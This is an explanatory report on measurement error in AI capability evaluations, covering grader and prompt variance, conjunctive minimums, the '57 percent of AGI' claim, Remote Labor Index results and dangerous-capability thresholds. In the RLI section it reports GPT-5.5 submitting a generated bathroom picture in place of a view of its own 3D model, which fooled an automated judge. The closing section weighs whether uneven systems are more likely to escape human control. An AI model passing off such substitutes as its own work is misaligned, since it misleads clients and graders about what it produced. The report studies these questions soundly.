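Miller advises against turning down the temperature instead. Temperature controls how random the answers are. At zero, a true-or-false question that the model got right 60 percent of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a 40 percent question becomes one it always gets wrong. In his example, the resulting score is no more precise than the score from a single ordinary run, and further runs can't make it more precise.

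Prompt wording can affect scores very little or a great deal. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tried four wordings on the multiple-choice test MMLU, and accuracy stayed between 83.9 and 85.3 percent. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which led to longer replies, many of which the software cut off. Messing excluded this wording because it changed the answer format. Including it and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised prompt wording's share of the error variance from about 3 percent to 70 percent.

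In another of Messing's examples, three AI models judged whether 141 answers were safe. Differences between these graders, including their disagreements over particular answers and prompts, made up 73 percent of the error variance. Checking that a grader agrees with itself doesn't reveal such differences. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an AI grader marked every response ten times, and for 83 percent of responses its highest and lowest marks were less than 1.5 points apart on a 10-point scale, but a severe grader could be just as consistent. Since Hendrycks and colleagues leave the grading to individual judgment, a second person's marks for the same GPT-5 answers would be more informative than a second set from the first person.

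Messing combines these errors in one formula. Without the terms for interactions between them, it is

variance = σ²(questions)/N + σ²(prompts)/V + σ²(graders)/M + σ²(runs)/(N × V × M × R)

Each σ² is the variance from one source, and N, V, M and R are the numbers of questions, wordings, graders and runs. An evaluator can estimate the variances from a small pilot study that tries several prompts and graders on the same questions.

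More questions can't compensate for having only one grader. Suppose graders differ by a standard deviation of 4 points. On the 50-question test, the combined standard error is √(6.5² + 4²) = 7.6 points. With 5,000 questions, the error from the questions falls to 0.65 points, but the total is still about 4. An evaluator who ignored the differences between graders would then report an interval about a sixth as wide as it should be. Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. When a single AI grader with a single prompt replaced the voters, the usual 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 78 percent of the time with 2,000 comparisons, and more often with 100.

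Most of this is fairly cheap to fix. In the safety example, Messing projected that three graders and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost of the simplest design. Five wordings and eight runs with the same three graders would cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the cost of the simplest design.

The harness is another source of error. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, publishes intervals that reflect only the variation between runs of the same 89 tasks. These intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models on its leaderboard. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. He advises treating an interval based only on repeated runs as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

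To compare two models, Miller recommends giving both the same questions and analyzing the difference between their scores on each one. Models tend to score poorly on the same questions, which cancels out much of the error. If their scores correlate at 0.5 across questions, this method can reduce the variance of the difference by up to half.

### Error in the human sample

A minimum taken from human scores is an estimate. If it is the 5th percentile of a sample of 100 adults, about five people scored below it, and the Wilson interval for the share of the population below that score runs from 2 to 11 percent. With 1,000 adults, it runs from 3.8 to 6.5 percent. Both intervals assume a random sample, and testing the AI system more doesn't narrow them.

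### Why several minimums magnify error

An error of two points in one score hardly affects an average, but it can reverse a pass decision. Suppose the minimum is 60 and the standard error is 5. A system with a true level of 61 will fail 42 percent of the time, and one with a true level of 59 will pass just as often.

Every additional minimum gives a qualified system another chance to fail. If it passes each of ten tests with probability 0.95 and the errors are independent, it passes all ten with probability

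0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

| Number of minimums | Chance of passing all, at 0.95 on each | Chance needed on each to pass all 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.95 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.995 |
| 40 | 13% | 0.9987 |

With a standard error of 5, a system's true score has to be about 8 points above the minimum for it to pass one test 95 percent of the time. To pass all of ten tests that often, its true score has to be about 13 points above the minimum on each.

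The errors are rarely independent, because the same graders and people may contribute to several baselines. A system may pass all ten dimensions only because one lenient grader marked everything. With such correlated errors, a qualified system's chance of passing all ten is higher than 60 percent, and it reaches 95 percent if the errors coincide completely.

A system with several weaknesses is less likely to pass falsely. The system at 59 has a 42 percent chance of passing one minimum, but if it scores 59 on two dimensions, it has only an 18 percent chance of passing both. Under the conjunctive rule, measurement error therefore causes mainly false failures, which is a reason to set moderate minimums.

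Only some pass decisions are sensitive to error. GPT-5 scores 0 for memory storage, and no plausible margin of error would raise that to a minimum of 3. If the minimum were 4, however, GPT-5 would pass on working memory, retrieval and vision with scores of exactly 4, and a slightly stricter grader could fail it on all three.

### Why the lowest observed score misleads

Suppose a system has a true level of 60 on all ten dimensions and each score has a standard error of 5. Its average score will be close to 60, but its lowest score will probably be well below that, because the lowest of ten scores is usually one with an unlucky error. For ten independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest is on average 1.54 standard errors below zero. The expected lowest score is therefore

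60 − 1.54 × 5 = 52.3

This bias depends on the shape of the profile. A second system might have a true level of 80 on nine dimensions and 55 on the tenth. Its lowest score would almost always come from the tenth, so its expected minimum would be about 55. Ranking the two systems by their lowest scores would tend to put the second ahead, although its true minimum is 5 points lower.

Dividing the dimensions more finely increases the bias. With 40 narrow abilities, all at a true level of 60 and with the same standard error, the expected minimum is 49. Narrower tests usually also have fewer questions, which would increase their standard errors and lower the expected minimum further.

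### More questions and retests

The most direct remedy is to ask more questions when it is unclear whether a system passes. A system that scores 65 against a minimum of 60 needs about 250 questions before an evaluator can be 95 percent confident that it is above the minimum. Fifty questions are more than enough if it scores 80.

The difficulty of the questions also matters. In the S-shaped model behind the demand scales, the information a question gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. A question that a borderline system gets right half the time gives almost three times as much information as one it gets right 90 percent of the time. An evaluator should therefore choose many questions near the 50 percent level for such a system.

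Retests also help, but the rule for using them matters. The table compares a qualified system with an unqualified one, assuming a minimum of 60, a standard error of 5, and fresh questions on every retest. The qualified system is about 8 points above the minimum on all ten dimensions. The unqualified one has a true level of 57 on one dimension and is certain to pass the others.

| Rule | Qualified system passes | Unqualified system passes |
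|---|---|---|
| One test per dimension | 60% | 27% |
| One retest after a failure, keeping the better score | 98% | 47% |
| Up to four retests, stopping at the first pass | Nearly 100% | 80% |
| Two tests of every dimension, using the average | 90% | 20% |

Keeping the better of the two scores lets nearly all the qualified systems pass, but almost doubles the false passes. Averaging the scores reduces both false passes and false failures. Repeating the same questions would help less, because it removes only the variation between runs.

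Developers can retest in private and publish only the best result. Messing calculates the expected gain from choosing the best of K attempts by multiplying the standard error by the average highest value of K standard normal draws. For 27 attempts and a standard error of 5 points, the gain is about 10 points. The number 27 comes from a case he describes, in which that many private variants of Llama 4 went through Chatbot Arena before launch and only the best score became public. Some of the spread in their scores may have reflected real differences between the variants. An evaluator should fix the number of attempts in advance and report all of them.

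### Confidence bounds

An evaluator can compare a confidence bound, rather than the score itself, with the minimum. With a minimum of 60 and a standard error of 5, a system passes a dimension if it scores above 68, fails if it scores below 52, and otherwise gets no verdict until it has taken more tests. Each verdict then has at most a 5 percent chance of being wrong.

With ten minimums, the evaluator needs to adjust the bound for failing but not the bound for passing. A system that is really below some minimum has at most a 5 percent chance of clearing the passing bound on that dimension, so its chance of passing all ten is no higher. But a system exactly at the minimum on every dimension has a 40 percent chance of scoring below 52, the failing bound, on at least one. Lowering that bound to about 47 keeps the overall chance of a false failure near 5 percent. The software package in *How to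 Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) makes a similar adjustment, automatically widening its intervals when it compares several models or prompts.

With this protection against false passes, a system would need a true level of about 81 on every dimension to clear all ten passing bounds 95 percent of the time. Such a strict requirement might be acceptable for a system that will handle a company's money unsupervised. For most other purposes, it would be better to reduce the standard error first.

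### Pooling estimates

Another remedy for noisy scores is to pull them towards an average. A simple version for one system is

estimate = average + r × (score − average)

where r is the share of the variation between its scores that reflects real differences and not error. For the system at 60 on every dimension, all the variation is error, so r is about 0 and every estimate moves back to roughly 60. This removes the bias of the minimum.

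The same formula would be harmful for the uneven system. Its true levels average 77.5, and about 71 percent of the variation between its scores reflects real differences. The formula would turn a score of 55 on the weak dimension into an estimate of 61, above a minimum of 60. The nine strong dimensions would then compensate for the weak one, which a conjunctive rule is meant to prevent.

Pooling scores from different subjects has a better record with people. *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) describes a test for prospective teachers that gives a subscore for each of four subjects. In all four, combining the subscore with the total score gave a more accurate estimate of the person's true level. The method relies on correlations between subjects among the people who took the test. There is no comparable evidence that a model's mathematics score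 helps to estimate its long-term memory, so evaluators should pool only across questions, runs and graders that measure the same ability.

### When a separate score adds information

Test publishers face a related question when they decide whether to report subscores. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, Haberman (2008) proposed reporting a subscore only if it estimates the person's true level in that subject better than the total score does.

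The comparison uses the proportional reduction in mean squared error, which is the fraction by which an estimate reduces the error compared with guessing the average for everyone. For an estimate based on the subscore, this equals the subscore's reliability, its correlation with the score on an equivalent version of the test. The subscore adds value if its reliability is greater than the proportional reduction for an estimate based on the total score.

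| Subject, 30 questions each | Reliability of the subscore | Figure for the total score |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

On the teachers' test, only the mathematics subscore qualifies. The total score estimates a candidate's knowledge of science better than the 30 science questions do, because it is based on four times as many questions and the subjects are closely related. Sinharay and colleagues also report a survey of 25 tests, 16 of which had no subscore worth reporting. In simulations, a subscore needed about 20 questions to be worth reporting, and a correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85 after correction for measurement error.

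They then cut the teachers' test into three short versions with ten science questions each. About 6,000 candidates scored in roughly the bottom quarter for science on the first version. Of these, 34 percent scored above that range on the second version and 49 percent on the third. Many would have taken extra science lessons because of bad luck.

These results count against reading much into the narrow abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues score at 1 percent each, such as planning, adaptation and the ten tests of speed. A point's weight doesn't determine how many questions lie behind it, so an evaluator could make any of these tests reliable. But one who asked only a question or two for each point would have almost no information about it. From the reliability of the 30 science questions, one can calculate that a single one would have a reliability of about 0.08. Feinberg and Wainer (2014),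 in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, estimate a subscore's added value as

1.15 + 0.51r₁ − 0.67r₂

where r₁ is its reliability and r₂ its correlation with the rest of the test, corrected for error. A result above 1 means that it is worth reporting. With r₁ at 0.08, r₂ would have to be below about 0.29, which is unusually low for human abilities. This is a rough guide, since the reliabilities in their own examples are all above 0.5.

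Haberman's test depends on how people differ from one another, so it doesn't transfer directly to AI. Like factor analysis, it can't assess an ability on which every model scores zero. But GPT-5's total score would be a very poor guide to its memory, so large gaps between whole dimensions can be worth reporting even when the tests are short. A single point for adaptation or pointer speed is much weaker evidence. An evaluator who wants to set a minimum for either one should first write at least 20 questions for it, or run enough timed trials to show that the result repeats.

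## Reporting a profile and judging claims made from it

Readers need to see the margin of error and the evaluator's choices behind a profile. If they see only the result, they can't tell how much of it comes from the system and how much from the evaluator. Other reasonable weights would have given GPT-5 a total of 50 or 66 instead of 57, and raising the minimum from 3 to 5 would have made it fail five dimensions instead of one.

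### What a usable report contains

Readers need a score with a margin of error for every dimension, and enough detail about the tests to interpret the scores. The table compares these requirements with what Hendrycks and colleagues published about GPT-5.

| What readers need | What they get for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| A score for every dimension | All ten, with the points for each part |
| A margin of error for each score | None |
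| The human group | A description of a well-educated adult, but no human sample |
| The system and its settings | GPT-5 in Auto mode |
| The date | October 2025 |
| The method of grading | Individual judgment |
| The weights | 10 points per dimension |
| The lowest dimensions | Memory storage at 0, speed at 3 |
| A composite beside the profile | 57 out of 100 |

The evaluator should also name the lowest-scoring dimensions in the text, because few readers will search a table for them. All this fits into a paragraph short enough for a news story. For example, in October 2025, GPT-5 in Auto mode earned 57 of 100 points on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. No group of people took the same tests, and the scores have no margins of error.

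Morris and colleagues suggest that developers put profiles in model cards, the documents they publish to describe a model. They think a profile should cover about ten to twenty cognitive abilities, since fewer might hide an important weakness and more would be unwieldy. They concede that the information could confuse users. They also suggest comparing the tested profile with the strengths and weaknesses users notice. A large difference could mean that ordinary users write worse prompts than the evaluators, or that the tests don't resemble what people use the system for.

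### "GPT-5 is 57 percent of the way to AGI"

The claim that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI is correct in the narrowest sense, because GPT-5 scored 57 on a scale whose designers equate 100 with AGI. But "of the way" suggests progress over time, so people naturally ask when AI will reach 100.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The score rose by 30 points in those 29 months, so at the same rate the remaining 43 points would take about 42 months, and AGI would arrive in early 2029. If each dimension is extrapolated separately, working memory, which rose by 2 points and needs 6 more, would reach full marks in late 2032. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't rise at all, so they would never reach full marks.

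Both calculations use the same scores, and neither is a forecast. Two models are too few to establish a trend. A third of the 30 points came from mathematics and from reading and writing, which now have full marks and can't add more. But a new method for long-term memory might earn most of the missing storage points at once. The score measures what a system could do on the day of the test. It doesn't show how hard the remaining problems are.

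The score also doesn't measure economic value. If OpenAI had halved the price of GPT-5, the model would have been worth more to its customers, but its score would still have been 57. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, Replacement AI, for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

The points in GPT-5's score of 57 don't represent shares of human work, and a job may depend entirely on an ability worth very few points. The score therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 could do 57 percent of human jobs, or 57 percent of the work in each. It also isn't a percentile, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 outperformed 57 percent of people. A percentile requires a human sample, and no single percentile could describe a system that is far above most people in mathematics and below nearly everyone in memory.

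### What a weak dimension predicts in use

A customer who learns that a system scored zero for memory storage will want to know which tasks it will fail. Burnell and colleagues expect each of their ten faculties to matter for some kind of real-world work, but researchers have yet to demonstrate this. Morris and colleagues add that until this is done, users and policymakers may struggle to interpret the high and low scores in a cognitive profile. The demand scales predict fairly well which test questions a model will get right, but answering a test question is very different from completing a piece of work.

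To link profile scores to performance on real work, researchers would need profiles of many systems and those systems' results on that work. They would also have to separate the effect of each ability from the rest. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a planning score would probably correlate with success at work even if the work required no planning. To show that planning matters, researchers would need systems that differ in planning but are otherwise similar, or an experiment that improves planning alone.

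The best-known experiment on AI's uneven performance at work predates all of these profiles. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it. On 18 realistic consulting tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster, and produced work more than 40 percent higher in quality than the group without it. The researchers chose another task, a business case, because GPT-4 could not do it well. On that task, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

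So a weakness in an AI system can leave its users worse off than if they had worked alone. The consultants could have ignored the model's advice on the business case, but many evidently trusted it. Morris and colleagues warn that a system's strengths may lead users to overestimate its abilities elsewhere. But the experiment doesn't show that the consultants would have learned of the weakness from a cognitive profile. The researchers chose the difficult task to suit their purpose and did not predict the failure from a low score on some dimension. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and people may since have learned to trust such systems more selectively.

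### Freelance projects and the AGI score

Newer evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, and the data company Scale AI. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark consists of 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, including building plans, animations, audio editing and data analysis. Half the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An AI system gets the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects for which a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

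GPT-5's automation rate was 1.67 percent, or 4 of 240 projects. The best system at the launch in October 2025 scored 2.5 percent. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that rates on the leaderboard had risen very quickly by November 10, 2026.

| System | Developer | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 1.67% |
| Claude Fable 5, the leader in July 2026 | Anthropic | 15.8% |
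| Gemini Argon 4 | Google | 17.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 41.3% |

The contrast between 57 points and 4 projects rules out reading the AGI score as a share of work. The score could still be correct, because a project fails if any important part of it is unacceptable, while the AGI score gives credit for each ability separately.

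GPT-5's profile may explain some of its failures. It scored zero on visual reasoning, and many of the projects involve 3D models, floor plans or video. In about 15 percent of the failed projects that Scale AI analyzed, the files were inconsistent, as when a house changed from one view to another. GPT-5 also scored zero on rhythm and musical judgment, and much newer systems still could not transcribe music in July 2026. These explanations are plausible, but they were made after the results were known. GPT-5 appears to be the only system with both an AGI score and an automation rate, and a correlation cannot be calculated from one system.

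Its most serious weakness probably played little part. Each RLI project is self-contained, and the benchmark excludes projects that require contact with the client or long-term evaluation. A system that forgets everything when a project ends could therefore get a perfect automation rate and still be unable to learn a job. Brand and Burnham (2026) make a similar point in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* about the RLI and two other benchmarks of digital work. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, they don't think high scores would mean that AI could take over whole professions.

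The length of a project is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, systems did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. In minutes, they finished some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at some work that a professional does quickly. One would expect this if success depends on which abilities a project requires. The RLI results can't show whether the ten dimensions are the right list of those abilities.

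### Reading the RLI figures

The RLI figures need the same care as a cognitive profile. Scale AI gives no confidence intervals for the automation rate. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by a single project, which is too little to rank one above the other. Claude Fable 5.2 completed about 99 projects and Astra about 50. The 95 percent intervals for their automation rates, calculated from these counts, are 35 to 48 percent and 16 to 26 percent, so the choice of projects is very unlikely to explain the gap by chance.

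Some of the progress since launch may come from better test conditions. The early systems had a budget of $30 per project. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for the more expensive Claude Fable 5, and up to 24 hours. It had also added a second AI agent to criticize the work and send it back for revision, which improved the results. GPT-5 might have completed more than four projects under the later conditions.

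A result can also change if it is reported before grading is finished. The Decoder first reported a rate of 16.1 percent for Claude Fable 5, based on 218 of the 240 projects. If the model had failed the remaining 22, its rate would have been 14.6 percent. The final rate was 15.8 percent.

The choice of grader made a much larger difference. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, where its overall success rate matched the human evaluators' rate of about 3 percent. It then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model. Catching this requires opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI agents still do badly. The judge ranked the AI models in nearly the same order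 as people did, so it could be used to track relative progress, but not to estimate how often the work would be good enough for a client.

According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety says the automation rate doubles every three months. That fits the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year, but it can't continue for long, because two more doublings would take the rate past 100 percent. The article also notes that the 41 percent applies only to these projects, not to all remote work. Using the RLI to forecast what will happen to jobs would be the same mistake as with the 57 percent.

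### Upper limits on dangerous capabilities

Judging whether a system is dangerous requires a different rule from judging whether it is general. A claim of generality depends on the lowest scores, because one serious weakness can refute it. But a single high score can be enough to make a system dangerous, and weaknesses elsewhere may not reduce the danger. For example, a system that can break into a power company's network is dangerous even if it scores poorly on recognizing music.

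AI developers' safety frameworks therefore focus on dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and set a limit for each. A system that crosses any of these limits needs stronger safeguards, whatever its average score. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The company trained the model to respect security boundaries and resist attempts to bypass its safeguards, and added automated checks to block harmful responses. Two months later, the model fell short of professional quality on about four out of five RLI projects. An evaluator who looked only at its average or its weakest ability could have missed its cybersecurity risk.

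Measurement error calls for the opposite kind of caution when a threshold is an upper limit on a dangerous capability. Suppose the limit is 60 and the standard error is 5. A system whose true level is exactly 60 will score below 52 only about 5 percent of the time, so a cautious evaluator would require safeguards for any score above 52. This lower cutoff causes more false alarms. A system with a true level of 50 would score above 52 about a third of the time. If it were tested on three such capabilities, with a true level of 50 on each and independent errors, it would set off at least one false alarm about 72 percent of the time. More testing is the best remedy because it reduces false alarms without raising the risk of missing a real danger.

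The testing conditions should be different too. A customer wants to know how a system performs in its ordinary harness, but an attacker will look for a better one. A different harness can change a score dramatically, as in the imaginary ARC-AGI-3 case, so a low score in a weak harness is poor evidence of safety. For an upper limit, the evaluator should use the strongest harness and the largest budget that a capable attacker could plausibly have.

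A human cognitive profile is the wrong tool for setting these limits. None of the ten dimensions is hacking or virology, and most of the scales stop at or near the top of the human range, and some dangers may begin only there. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore define Cyberwarfare AI separately from AGI, as a system that can design and carry out sophisticated, multi-stage campaigns against critical infrastructure. A dangerous task may also combine several abilities that are each unremarkable, so the limit should apply to performance on the whole task.

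A profile also omits what Burnell and colleagues call propensities, which are what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Two systems with identical scores might differ in how readily they take risks or follow harmful instructions, so no cognitive score can establish that a system is safe to deploy.

### Whether uneven systems are safer

Morris and colleagues offer two opposing hypotheses about how jaggedness affects risk. One is that uneven systems are more dangerous. A system might be superhuman at coding or science but have little awareness of context, which they call the Golem Problem. It could pursue a narrowly defined goal without anticipating the consequences, and people could misuse its exceptional skills.

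The other hypothesis is that uneven systems are safer because they still depend on people's help where they are weak. On this view, an even system would be more likely to escape human control. Morris and colleagues give no data for either and call for research on both.

Both could be correct, since the first is mainly about accidents and misuse and the second is about a system acting on its own. Which applies depends on where the system is weak. For example, two systems with z-scores of 3 on nine abilities and −3 on the tenth both have a jaggedness index of 1.8. The one that is weak at planning may be unable to complete a long attack without help, while the one with poor awareness of consequences may complete a long task and do a great deal of damage on the way.

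The second hypothesis also assumes that the people who fill the gaps are careful and well-meaning. A criminal who is good at planning would supply what the first system lacks, and better software might do so without any person. Even well-meaning people may not correct a system's mistakes. The consultants in the 2023 experiment could have corrected GPT-4, yet those who used it got the business case wrong more often than those who didn't. This evidence is indirect, since they weren't supervising an autonomous system, but it is a reason not to count on human involvement as a safeguard.

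Morris and colleagues suggest that a large change in the jaggedness index from one model to the next could be an early warning. But a regulator would not know whether to worry about a fall in the index, because it would be good news under the first hypothesis and bad news under the second. Researchers could investigate this by comparing systems with similar average scores but different weaknesses, and recording how often each causes harm in simulated tasks, both alone and with a person in charge.
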